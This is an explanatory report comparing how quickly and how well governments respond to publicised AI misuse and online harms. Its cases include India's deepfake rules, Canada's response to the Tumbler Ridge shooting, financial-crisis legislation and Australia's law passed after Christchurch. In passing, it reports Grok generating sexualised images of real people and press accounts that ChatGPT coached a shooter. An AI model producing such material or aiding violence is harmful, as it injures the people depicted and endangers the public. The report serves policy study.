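# How fast and how well governments respond to publicised AI misuse

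## What counts as a fast response and a good one

When news spreads that someone has used an AI system to cause harm, governments come under pressure to act at once. They may enforce existing law, use emergency powers or write new rules, and these responses differ a great deal in how soon they take effect and how well they work. Comparing them requires agreeing on which moments to date and which effects to test. A case from India illustrates most of the difficulties in making that comparison.

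In early November 2023 a deepfake video of the film actress Rashmika Mandanna spread across Indian social media. A deepfake is footage that AI has generated or altered to pass as a real person. According to the fact-checking site Alt News, the actor Amitabh Bachchan called the video a strong case for legal action on 5 November, and Mandanna wrote the next day that she found it extremely scary. On 7 November the central government issued an advisory telling large social media companies to identify deepfakes and remove them within 36 hours of a report, according to the Deccan Herald. Delhi police opened a case on 10 November under the forgery provisions of the Indian Penal Code and two sections of the Information Technology Act. They announced an arrest on 20 January 2024. PTI's *Wanted to increase followers* (2024) describes the suspect as a 23-year-old graduate who, an official said, made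 the video to gain followers for an Instagram fan page.

India's advisory came two days after the outcry, but it mostly repeated duties that platforms already had. MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), a written answer to parliament from the technology ministry, lists those duties. The IT Rules of 2021 gave platforms at most 36 hours to take down unlawful content after a court order, a government notice or a complaint from the person impersonated. The limit was 24 hours when an individual complained of nude, sexual or morphed images of themselves. Bar and Bench (2026) reported that the ministry amended the rules on 10 February 2026 to add duties aimed at AI-generated content. The amendments require labels on synthetic material and cut the deadline for removing flagged unlawful content to three hours, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *India introduces mandatory labelling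 for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. India therefore took two days, eleven weeks or more than two years to respond, depending on which act is counted.

### Four routes

Enforcing existing law is usually the quickest way to start, since nobody has to draft anything. The Delhi police did this, as did the states in Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). Those states accuse OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of breaking their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. But legislators wrote forgery law long before synthetic video existed, so a defendant can argue that it doesn't cover the new conduct. A conviction also binds only the person convicted.

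A government may also hold a standing emergency power, which is legal authority, granted before any incident, to order urgent action for a limited time. The European Union's financial markets regulator used such a power in 2018 to ban the sale of binary options, a kind of short-term bet on prices, to ordinary investors for three months at a time. Such a power exists only where lawmakers anticipated a similar harm. Proposals to create one for AI focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because a frontier model of two years ago may be an ordinary product now, a law that uses the term needs a fixed threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training.

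Canada relied on persuasion instead in its dealings with OpenAI in 2026. In February a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned her from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company and obtained promises. At the end of April, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* (2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still working out which of OpenAI's safety protocols it would get to see.

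Regulators can also issue a rule without prior consultation. Normally an agency publishes a draft, collects comments and then settles the text. In the United States, an interim final rule takes effect first, and the agency collects comments afterwards and may then revise it. The agency must show good cause for skipping the usual step, and a court can strike down the rule if it finds the cause too weak. How much time this saves depends on where the delay lies. DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), a notice from an Indian industry body, dates the draft of India's deepfake rules to October 2025, so consultation and redrafting took about four months. Skipping consultation would not have shortened the other twenty-three months, which passed before the draft was published.

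Passing a new statute tends to be the slowest response, but it reaches furthest. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a law that New York's governor signed on 28 October 2026. The law bars chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" with children under 18. The state attorney general can sue violators, and the penalties include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. Unlike a prosecutor working with existing law, a legislature can create new penalties like these.

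Canada's legislation has taken longer. By 30 April, the government had promised an online harms bill but had not decided whether it would cover chatbots. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, four months after the shooting, would place a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind chatbots, as Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. The bill was still a proposal on 29 September, when Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether he meant that bill or another. Australia's parliament acted much faster, passing a law on violent video about three weeks after the Christchurch mosque shootings of 2019.

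Any of these can include a sunset clause or a pre-agreed trigger. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless somebody renews it. The legislature then has to decide again when tempers have cooled and there is some evidence about how the measure worked, though it can also renew out of habit. A pre-agreed trigger is a condition that starts a set response when it is met, so the debate about whether to act takes place before the event. For example, US stock exchanges halt trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close.

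### Four dates

Four dates make responses comparable across these routes. The Mandanna case fills them in as follows.

| Date | What it marks | Mandanna deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Wide publicity | The harm becomes general news | 5–6 November 2023 |
| First official act | Any public step by an official body, binding or not | 7 November 2023 (advisory) |
| First binding measure | The first official act after the incident that someone is legally obliged to obey | Arrest, announced 20 January 2024 |
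| First enforcement | An authority first applies the law to a particular person or company | Arrest, announced 20 January 2024 |

The last two dates are the same here because the police used existing law, so the arrest was the first thing anyone had to obey. With new law the two dates differ, sometimes by years, because a new rule binds only from the day it takes effect. That day is 20 February 2026 for India's amended rules and 1 January 2027 for New York's chatbot law. A government that uses existing law first and writes new law later therefore needs two sets of dates, or the arrest will hide how long the new rule took.

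The first official act is the easiest of the four to produce and the least informative, because its date shows only when officials began paying attention. A minister can issue a statement or summon a company within days. Solomon met senior OpenAI leaders two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) quotes him as disappointed that the company had brought no substantial new safety measures.

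Wide publicity is the hardest to define. It rests on the idea of a focusing event, a sudden, widely publicised harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland tightened it in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, gives the resulting definition: the event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals possible harm to a definable place or community, and policy makers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will move a government, and many do not. *During Disaster* notes that school shootings seize attention but seldom lead to policy change. Any set of cases in which governments responded therefore leaves out the scandals that led to no response,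 and will make governments look quicker than they are.

Tumbler Ridge also casts doubt on the assumption that officials and the public learn of misuse at the same time. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, recounts that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence and that the company suspended her account in June 2025. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting on 10 February 2026, and the public learned of the ChatGPT connection in the following weeks. A response time counted from publicity therefore starts about eight months after the company suspended the account.

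An evidence pipeline, made up of the reporting duties, databases and investigators that bring facts about incidents to officials, is meant to close that gap. The databases cannot do this alone. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examines the two best-known public ones, the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The AI Incident Database counts an "alleged harm or near harm event" as an incident, while the OECD monitor lists events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as hazards. Both rely heavily on press coverage, and the OECD's filters also admit stories about general patterns that describe no single event. Because databases that depend on the press record a harm at roughly the time the public learns of it, only a duty on companies to report could have brought the June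 2025 suspension to officials in time.

Publicity does not track severity either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) urges policymakers to build tools that flag overrepresented incidents, such as viral cases of low severity. A government can respond within days to a minor harm with a famous victim and never respond to a serious one that drew little coverage, and the four dates would show only the fast response.

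### Misuse by a person and failure of a system

The Mandanna case was misuse, because a person chose to do harm and the software did what its user wanted. In a failure, the system causes harm that its user did not seek, for instance by inventing an accusation against a real person or leaking private data. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes both, since it covers the "development, use or malfunction" of a system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that as AI regulation spreads, such definitions determine who has which legal obligations and liabilities.

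According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), reports of AI harm usually concern model failures such as biased outputs. Security reporting, by contrast, presumes an attacker who exploits a flaw and an operator who is harmed by it and can patch it. A government can respond to misuse by punishing the user, restricting access to the tool or ordering platforms to take down the content it produced. When a model fails, the government has to make the developer repair or withdraw the system, because punishing users would not fix the fault.

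Many scandals involve both human and AI failures. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, requested sexualised images of real people and the system produced them. The Tumbler Ridge shooting has changed category as facts came out. In April, Canadian ministers said the software had flagged the shooter but OpenAI's human assessors had decided against telling the police. Marc Miller, the culture minister, called it "fundamentally a human error". By late September, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached her. The remedy is a duty to report threats if the April account is the whole story, but the model also needs changing if the September reports are right.

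### Four tests of quality

A good response should first address the cause of the harm. India's arrest reached the person the police held responsible, and the three-hour deadline can limit how far a video spreads. Labels do less, since a person who means to deceive can look for a tool that doesn't add them. But judging a response this way requires an accurate account of the cause, and Tumbler Ridge shows how long that can take to establish. Solomon gave this as his reason for waiting to see OpenAI's information before regulating, and repeated the old line that "hard cases make bad laws". A new law also doesn't show that lawmakers understood the cause. DeLeo and colleagues warn that legislation after a disaster is not evidence of learning, because much of it simply sends more money to existing institutions.

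Whether a measure survives the courts and later amendment is also evidence of its quality. A rule that a judge strikes down, or that a legislature weakens two years later, was probably a poor one. But courts also quash sound rules over procedure, and bad laws can last because nobody with a claim can afford to sue or because repeal would make legislators look lenient. Amendments are even harder to interpret. The Indian government amended its 2021 rules in October 2022, April 2023 and February 2026, which could mean that the original was defective or that the rules needed ordinary upkeep as the technology changed. Judging an amendment requires reading the text to see whether it extended the rule's purpose or retreated from it.

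It is easier to count how often a law is used. In 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA to fight online sex trafficking. The law created criminal penalties for people who promote or facilitate prostitution and trafficking through their control of online platforms, and it let some victims sue for damages. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the law three years later, prosecutors had brought charges under it once, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021).

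If a law leads to only one case, it may be ineffective, or it may have frightened people into complying and left prosecutors little to do. To tell which, one has to look at how the people subject to the law behaved. FOSTA did change behaviour. Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted that people lost access to websites they had used to advertise and communicate about the sex trade. The law therefore had a large effect with almost no enforcement. That doesn't show that it reduced trafficking, and Brookings thought it might even have hindered investigations.

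A response should also be judged by the harm it does to people who have done nothing wrong. Studies that Brookings cites suggest that FOSTA probably put sex workers at greater risk, since many who lost those websites had to work on the street. Critics also said that it chilled lawful speech. Such harms are real but badly measured. They fall on people with little political voice, no agency has a duty to tally them, and researchers take years to produce even tentative findings, by which time the law is well established. A short takedown deadline creates a similar problem. A platform with three hours to judge a flagged video has good reason to delete first and check later, and enforcement figures will not include the people whose lawful satire is removed.

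## The dispute over writing rules after a scandal

Legal scholars disagree about whether legislatures should write rules while a scandal is still in the news. Most of their evidence comes from American financial law, because Congress has often passed major financial statutes just after a crash or a fraud. The best-known attack on the practice, by Yale law professor Roberta Romano, concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed how American public companies must run and check their accounts.

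Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after revelations of fraudulent accounting. The House of Representatives passed a bill the following April, but the Senate did little with it until a second accounting scandal broke at the telecoms company WorldCom that summer. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, about eight months after Enron's bankruptcy and three months before the midterm elections.

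### Ready-made answers

Congress could move that fast because it drew on existing proposals. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, traced much of the act to ideas that had circulated for years without success. The act stopped accounting firms from selling certain consulting services to the companies they audited, which Congress had considered doing in the 1970s. Arthur Levitt, as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, had pushed for a full ban and settled for a partial one in 2000. Congress gave less thought to the act's ban on company loans to executives. Both chambers' bills had only required companies to disclose such loans, until two senators replaced that requirement with a ban through a floor amendment that nobody debated.

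Romano then compared the act's requirements with the research. The act required listed companies to fill their audit committees, which oversee the accounts, entirely with independent directors. Of sixteen studies on whether full independence improves a company's performance or the honesty of its accounts, ten found no benefit and one gave inconsistent results. Romano judged three of the remaining five unreliable. A few studies suggested that having a financial expert on the committee mattered more than full independence, yet the act only required companies to disclose whether they had one. Romano admits that these studies can't prove cause, since well-run companies may simply prefer expert directors. But the main findings were available to Congress, and legislators ignored them.

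The people who might have objected couldn't easily do so. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also collapsed, which discredited accountants and business lobbyists generally. Republicans who had doubts dropped their own bill for the Democrats' version because they didn't want voters to see them as obstructive. Romano found similar haste behind a 1921 law on grain futures, which farm groups won during a slump in crop prices that speculators had not caused. She also noted that the stock market crash of October 1987 led to no great increase in regulation, so a crisis makes such laws possible but not certain.

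Romano's account mostly takes the public alarm as given. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to explain it in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In the cascades Kuran and Sunstein described, one person voices a fear, others treat it as evidence and repeat it, and some who doubt it keep quiet to protect their reputations. Each repetition brings the danger to mind more easily, which makes it seem more likely. Activists can start such a cascade deliberately.

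Kuran and Sunstein thought cascades could also do good by drawing attention to a danger that officials have neglected. They proposed insulating civil servants from sudden public demands and setting up a scientific database that anyone could consult during a scare. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected to Sunstein's wider preference for expert cost-benefit analysis. They argued that disputes over risk are partly disputes over values, and that a purely expert procedure hides this. This applies to some AI misuse. People who want to outlaw sexual deepfakes object to the act itself, so an expert's finding that few people are affected would not settle whether to pass the law.

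### The reply: a crisis may be the only opening

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, agrees that financial reform tends to follow crashes but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, about the act Congress passed in 2010 after the global financial crisis, Coffee (2012) argues that the financial industry usually has more say over the rules than investors do. The industry is cohesive and well funded, while investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised. A crisis changes this for a while by making it worthwhile for ambitious politicians to organise everyone else. Afterwards, regulators implement the new law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and Congress eventually trims it, a cycle Coffee calls the Regulatory Sine Curve. By 2012, regulators had already relaxed Dodd-Frank's rules on executive pay. If Coffee is right, a legislature that waits for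 calm before acting will probably pass no reform.

Levitt's failed ban on consulting by auditors fits both accounts. Romano sees a proposal that lacked evidence and got through when nobody was checking. On Coffee's theory, it could be a sound proposal that the accounting industry blocked until scandal weakened the industry. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the ban was worth having, and scholars disagreed about the merits of the whole act. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that Congress had drafted the act unevenly and vetted it poorly, but thought it had improved corporate governance. Brown also said that there was not yet definitive data on whether some provisions cost more than they were worth.

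Romano replied to Coffee in 2014 in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, rejecting the picture of a scattered public facing a united industry. Labour unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby on financial rules in calm years as well as bad ones, and businesses often disagree with one another, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. This argument is stronger for finance than for a new technology. Pension funds have money at stake every year, but the victims of an AI system may not know they have a common interest until a scandal reveals it.

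Her other point is harder to answer. Coffee holds that hurried laws contain flaws but that regulators soon fix them. If industry dominates those regulators once the crisis has passed, it is odd to trust them to do so. One flaw in Sarbanes-Oxley was the cost to small companies of having auditors vouch for their internal controls, and exempting even the smallest took eight years and another act of Congress.

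Dodd-Frank also shows that a quickly passed statute can hide a slow response. Congress ordered regulators to write 400 rules and conduct 87 studies, and by the act's first anniversary regulators had missed 104 deadlines. Romano suspects that legislators like delegating to agencies because they can take credit for acting and blame an agency if things go wrong.

### Laws with an end date

Romano would let legislators pass a law during a scandal but make it expire, since she thinks no one facing re-election will put off acting. In her 2014 version of the proposal, the law lapses after five or six years unless Congress re-enacts it. Congress and the president appoint a panel of independent experts, who can demand information from agencies and companies and who judge the law against criteria written into its original text. For Dodd-Frank, the criteria might include whether banks had become safer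 and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. If the congressional committees ignore the panel's recommendation, the whole chamber votes on it anyway.

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen had already defended expiry dates on broader grounds in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators cast the second vote in a calmer mood and with better evidence. Gersen adds that lobbyists have more reason to be honest, because they will need to return to legislators who can punish them for earlier deception. Gersen thought expiry dates worthwhile only where uncertainty is high. If the legislature was probably right the first time, an expiry date makes it pass the same law twice and gives opponents an easy chance to block its renewal.

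Congress has treated expiring laws in different ways. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers, and set about half of the new powers to lapse at the end of 2005. After an intense debate and a three-month extension, legislators renewed most of them in March 2006. The legal blog post *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking* points out that they also added privacy protections. Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004. It extended a hiring tax credit, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on employers. Gersen concluded that the quality of these reviews varies a great deal, even for the same law over time.

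He also acknowledged that legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary. Companies that expect it to lapse may put off costly changes, and a review would then conclude that the law achieved less than it could have. Kysar (2011) went further in *Lasting Legislation*, arguing that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

Coffee objects that financial institutions would capture the review because it would take place after the public had lost interest. He also quoted the complaint in Spence and Prentice's *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance* (2007) that Romano, who faults Congress for legislating without evidence, had offered no evidence that such clauses do any good on balance.

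Romano answers by citing the record of the American states. Thirty-five legislatures passed sunset laws in the late 1970s to review their agencies, and more than twenty still had some form of review when she wrote. Studies found the early reviews successful on balance, since the states closed some agencies, though no major ones, and ran others better. She accepts that this research is limited and mostly qualitative. It also concerns established agencies, so it is weak support for applying the method to a law passed in alarm. On capture, she argues that public hearings on a law's renewal would draw more press attention than an agency quietly rewriting its rules.

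### Studies of many laws

Individual laws can be cited in support of either side, so several researchers have turned to counts. In *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano (2024) examined 25 important American banking laws passed since the founding of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. She classed ten as crisis laws because Congress passed them during one of three banking crises or within two years of its end. She then counted the words imposing constraints in federal banking regulations, leaving out laws whose aftermath overlapped with another's. The count rose by 17 per cent in the year after a crisis law and by 3 per cent after other laws. Over two years the figures were 26 and 10 per cent, but that comparison included only five crisis laws, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

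Romano calls the pattern a ratchet, but growth alone doesn't show that Congress made mistakes. If calm years leave banks too lightly regulated, as Coffee believes, a surge after a crisis may be a correction. Romano's figures do count against one part of his theory, because the text of the rules seldom shrank for long. The largest fall came in the late 1990s, and new rules had more than made up for it by the early 2000s. But Coffee expects much of the erosion to happen in enforcement, which Romano says a word count can miss. The savings and loan crisis of 1984 to 1991 fits her pattern badly. It led to six statutes, yet regulation grew by only about 2 per cent a year, compared with 11 or 12 per cent around the other two crises.

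Her follow-up paper, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, attributes part of the difference to heavy media coverage, which gives legislators a reason to pass laws with a large effect. It also finds that crisis laws tend to come from more liberal Congresses. Those Congresses might well have regulated more even without a crisis, so some of the apparent effect of crises may be due to elections.

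*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compared American states over 25 years. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in that state introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills. The effect on enacted laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republican control, laws loosening gun restrictions became much more common, while under Democratic control the study found no significant effect. This is close to Romano's description of 2002, in which proposals were ready before there was an occasion to pass them.

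The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies published no draft for about 35 per cent of major federal rules and 44 per cent of the rest between 2003 and 2010. In a sample of 123 major rules issued without a draft, agencies invited comments afterwards on 77, but never responded to the comments on 26 of those. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule. Many of these rules were routine, so the figures don't measure reactions to scandal, but they suggest that the safeguard in an interim final rule, the promise to consider comments afterwards, fails about a third of the time.

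In *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), Britain's House of Lords Constitution Committee examined bills that Parliament hurries through, relying more on testimony than on numerical data. It wanted ministers to explain why a bill had to move so quickly and whether the people affected had been able to comment. It also recommended a presumption that such bills contain a sunset clause.

Nobody appears to have published the most useful comparison, which is whether courts strike down or legislatures amend hurried laws more often than other laws. Gersen wrote in 2007 that there was "scant evidence" on whether laws passed just after a shock are systematically good or bad, and Romano's later counts measure only volume. Courts also strike down rules that took years to write. The Securities and Exchange Commission had spent well over a decade on a rule about shareholders' power to nominate directors when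 a federal appeals court struck it down in 2011, because the agency had not properly weighed its costs and benefits.

### Acting early on AI

Some advocates of AI regulation want to avoid this problem by writing rules before the scandal. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier models and asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the history of the internet, tobacco and energy to argue that early decisions about a technology are hard to reverse. Tobacco companies knew smoking was harmful long before the public had the evidence. The report therefore argues that legislators shouldn't insist on waiting for damage when they can also learn from modelling, simulation and experience with earlier technologies. It recommends that developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents, and that the law protect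 whistleblowers and encourage outside testing. California adopted several of these ideas in SB 53 later that year.

Romano's criticism applies less to duties to disclose and report than to the Sarbanes-Oxley mandates, because legislators can impose such duties without knowing what will cause the next accident. She made a similar point in 2005, when she wrote that Congress could have turned its mandates into disclosure requirements.

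Even so, early rules can target the wrong risk. Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Banking offers a more damaging example. Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, took from 1998 to 2004 to negotiate. Specialists wrote it without a crisis hurrying them. Yet Romano argues that the Basel rules treated home mortgages so favourably that banks around the world bought too many of the same assets, which helped turn an American mortgage slump into a global crisis. She blames how quickly finance changes and how firms adapt to rules. Both problems are at least as bad in AI.

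Basel II also shows that waiting for the facts, as Canada's AI minister preferred to do after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, does not guarantee good rules. Its negotiators had six years of expert study and still made mistakes. The California report proposes letting officials revise a threshold as models change, and replace the measure itself if it stops tracking danger. Romano would also let regulators exempt some firms from a rule and compare them with firms that follow it. Such an experiment is easier to justify for audit committees than for frontier models, where an exempted developer might cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

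## Online safety: the Christchurch video and Australia's three-week law

Romano's complaint about hurried statutes applies well to an Australian law of April 2019. On 15 March that year, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. By 6 April, Australia had new criminal offences in force for online companies that failed to remove such footage. New Zealand relied on its 1993 censorship law and took almost three years to add to it.

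### How the video spread

The broadcast lasted about 17 minutes. According to Facebook's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019), the video had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and the first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before anyone alerted the company, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million at upload, but some 300,000 got onto the site first. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) explains that its software compared new uploads with a digital fingerprint of the original, and that screen recordings were harder to catch. The original had about 4,000 views before Facebook took it down, so most people who saw the video probably saw a copy.

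### A new offence in three weeks

Australian officials began with persuasion. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, arranged for internet providers to block sites carrying the video voluntarily, according to eSafety's *Submission Parliamentary Joint Committee on Law Enforcement Inquiry* (2021). On 26 March the prime minister chaired a summit with the platforms and providers. That Saturday the government announced its plan for a new law, as Australasian Lawyer's *Often bad or ineffective policy is made when rushed through Parliament* (2019) reported. The Senate took up the bill on 3 April and the House of Representatives on 4 April. Both passed it unamended and with little debate, according to Conventus Law (2019).

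Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Act 2019* covers recordings and streams of terrorist acts, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape and violent kidnapping. It applies only to material that the perpetrator or an accomplice produced and that reasonable people would find offensive. Social media services, websites and hosting companies commit an offence if they do not remove such material "expeditiously". Prosecutors must show that the company was reckless, meaning it knew of a substantial risk that it was carrying the material and took that risk without justification. Foreign companies are also liable if people in Australia can reach the material. Companies must also tell the Australian Federal Police within a reasonable time about footage of such violence in Australia.

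An individual who fails to remove material faces up to three years in prison, a fine of about A$2.1 million at 2019 rates, or both. For a company, the maximum fine is A$10.5 million or 10 per cent of its annual turnover, whichever is greater. Only the Attorney-General can approve a prosecution. Parliament did not define "expeditious", so a company can't tell beforehand whether a court would accept an hour or a day.

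The commissioner can notify a company that it is carrying abhorrent violent material. The notice doesn't order the company to do anything, but if the case reaches court, the judge must presume that the company was reckless unless it can point to evidence that it wasn't.

Lawyers and technology companies objected mostly to the haste. The Law Council of Australia, the national body for the legal profession, said that a parliamentary committee should have examined the bill, according to Mumbrella's *Industry groups attack government over internet streaming bill*. StartupAUS, which represents start-ups, wanted the committee on intelligence and security to examine it, ARN's *Industry, lawmakers lash poor govt consultation* reported. Gizmodo Australia's *YouTube, Facebook, Twitter targeted by strict new social media laws in Australia* (2019) quotes Mike Cannon-Brookes of the software company Atlassian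 as saying that News Corp, the technology industry and the Law Council rarely agree but had all opposed the bill.

The Law Council also feared for press freedom and for whistleblowers who publish evidence of atrocities, as The Lawyer Mag's *'Rammed-through' social-media law disappoints Australia's peak legal body* (2019) reported. The Act partly addresses these concerns. A bystander's video falls outside the definition, and the Act exempts professional journalists' reports in the public interest, academic research and reasonable advocacy for a change in the law. An activist who reposts a soldier's own recording of a killing is in a weaker position. The platform, not the activist, would face prosecution, and it has little reason to check whether an exemption applies.

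The government's explanatory memorandum, quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2019), justified the law on the grounds that Christchurch had shown the potential of live streaming for such abuse. That is a reason to legislate, but it doesn't explain why a committee could not have had a few weeks to review the bill. An election was close, and the blog accuses both the government and the Labor opposition of opportunism. Labor's Mark Dreyfus told the House that his party believed social media companies must do more. Like the Republicans who dropped their own bill in 2002, Labor had little to gain by opposing the government's bill.

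### New Zealand's censor

New Zealand's chief censor, David Shanks, already had the power to "call in" any publication and classify it. According to the Classification Office, which he led, he called in the video on 16 March and a team of five advisers assessed it. The office classified the video as "objectionable", which made viewing or sharing it an offence. The decision is dated 18 March, and Shanks announced it on 20 March. An independent review board upheld the ban on 14 June, less than three months after the decision.

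But the ban gave officials no way to make foreign platforms comply. In *New tools to deal with harmful illegal material online* (2021), the Department of Internal Affairs welcomed an act that filled this gap and said it had previously relied on voluntary requests. The Parliament of New Zealand's *Urgent Interim Classification of Publications and Prevention of Online Harm* amendment (2021) also lets the censor act before completing a full assessment.

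The chief censor can make an interim assessment only if they believe there is an urgent need to tell the public that a publication is likely to be objectionable. The office may then rely on readily available information and shorten the time for interested parties to comment. The interim assessment has the same legal effect as a full ban. It lapses after 20 working days, or earlier if the office reaches a final decision. The office must ignore the interim assessment when making its final decision.

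While the interim ban lasts, an inspector can order an online host, in New Zealand or abroad, to take the publication down by a set time. A host that refuses risks a penalty of up to NZ$200,000. The host can also ask the office for a full classification. If the office doesn't confirm the ban, both the ban and the order lapse. This works as a sunset clause for a single decision and, unlike the expiring statutes that Romano favours, forces officials to review that decision within a month.

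The bill took seventeen months to pass. According to The Hugo Group (2021), only the governing Labour Party supported it at its first reading in February 2021, and the other parties said it restricted free speech too much. A committee then made many changes to address human rights concerns, mainly about a proposed electronic filter to block banned material. The final act contains no filter, and only the small ACT party voted against it.

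The Classification Office first used the interim power in May 2022, after a racist mass shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Its *Annual Report 2021/22* (2022) states that the office banned two publications within hours of their appearance online and confirmed both bans within the 20 working days allowed. The ban in 2019 had taken two days, so the interim power saved a little time. The power to order hosts to act was a larger gain.

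### The voluntary protocols

On 15 May 2019 New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies promised to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Its supporters later agreed a non-binding crisis protocol, under which governments and companies alert one another when footage of an attack begins to spread. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, has its own procedure, also non-binding, for sharing digital fingerprints of a video so that each company can find copies on its own service.

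Australia agreed its own protocol with internet providers in December 2019. As eSafety describes it, the protocol covers an "online crisis event", in which terrorist or extremely violent material spreads widely online in a way likely to cause significant harm to Australians. The eSafety commissioner may then have providers block sites for a limited period. The protocol works as a kind of pre-agreed trigger, although the commissioner still has to judge whether an event meets the threshold.

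The commissioner had already applied such a threshold that October, when an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, was streamed on the gaming platform Twitch. The commissioner decided it was not a crisis event, because the footage had not spread far and people were failing to upload it to the biggest platforms. eSafety found related material on three websites and sent notices under the new Act, and the sites removed all of it.

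### Wakeley and the limits of a removal order

Parliament gave eSafety stronger powers in the Online Safety Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022. The regulator can now order a service to remove "class 1" material within 24 hours, wherever it is hosted. Class 1 material is roughly what Australia's film classifiers would refuse to classify.

On the evening of 15 April 2024, a man stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in Wakeley, Sydney. An 11-second video of the attack spread online. The 2019 Act probably did not cover the video, since the attacker doesn't appear to have recorded it. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), eSafety emailed X, formerly Twitter, the same day and filed an informal removal request the next. It then ordered X to take all reasonable steps to remove 65 posts. eSafety (2024) stated that it sent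 a similar notice to Meta and that Google, Microsoft, Snap and TikTok cooperated without one.

X agreed to geoblock the posts, which meant hiding them from internet addresses in Australia. The many Australians who use virtual private networks, which route their connection through another country, could still see the video, so eSafety wanted X to remove the posts worldwide. On 22 April Justice Geoffrey Kennett granted a temporary injunction ordering X to hide them from all its users. X's lawyer had only just received the papers. The judge extended the order twice so that X could prepare its case and he could consider it, then refused on 13 May to extend it again.

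Kennett agreed with eSafety that "removal" meant making the video inaccessible to everyone physically in Australia, including people using VPNs. But the law required only "reasonable" steps. Worldwide removal would mean an Australian official deciding what people in other countries could see, and Kennett held that Parliament would have needed much clearer words to allow that. Both sides' experts agreed that an American court would not enforce such an order, and the video was available elsewhere. He added that X could easily have justified removing the posts voluntarily, as other platforms had.

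eSafety dropped the case on 5 June, before a full trial. X had separately asked a tribunal to review the original notice, and the parties settled that dispute later in 2024. eSafety (2024) said it preferred to await a government review of the law. The judge's reading was therefore provisional, but eSafety has since worked within it. In October 2025 it ordered X and Meta to remove footage of killings in the United States and accepted geoblocking as compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued removal notices to X and Meta* (2025).

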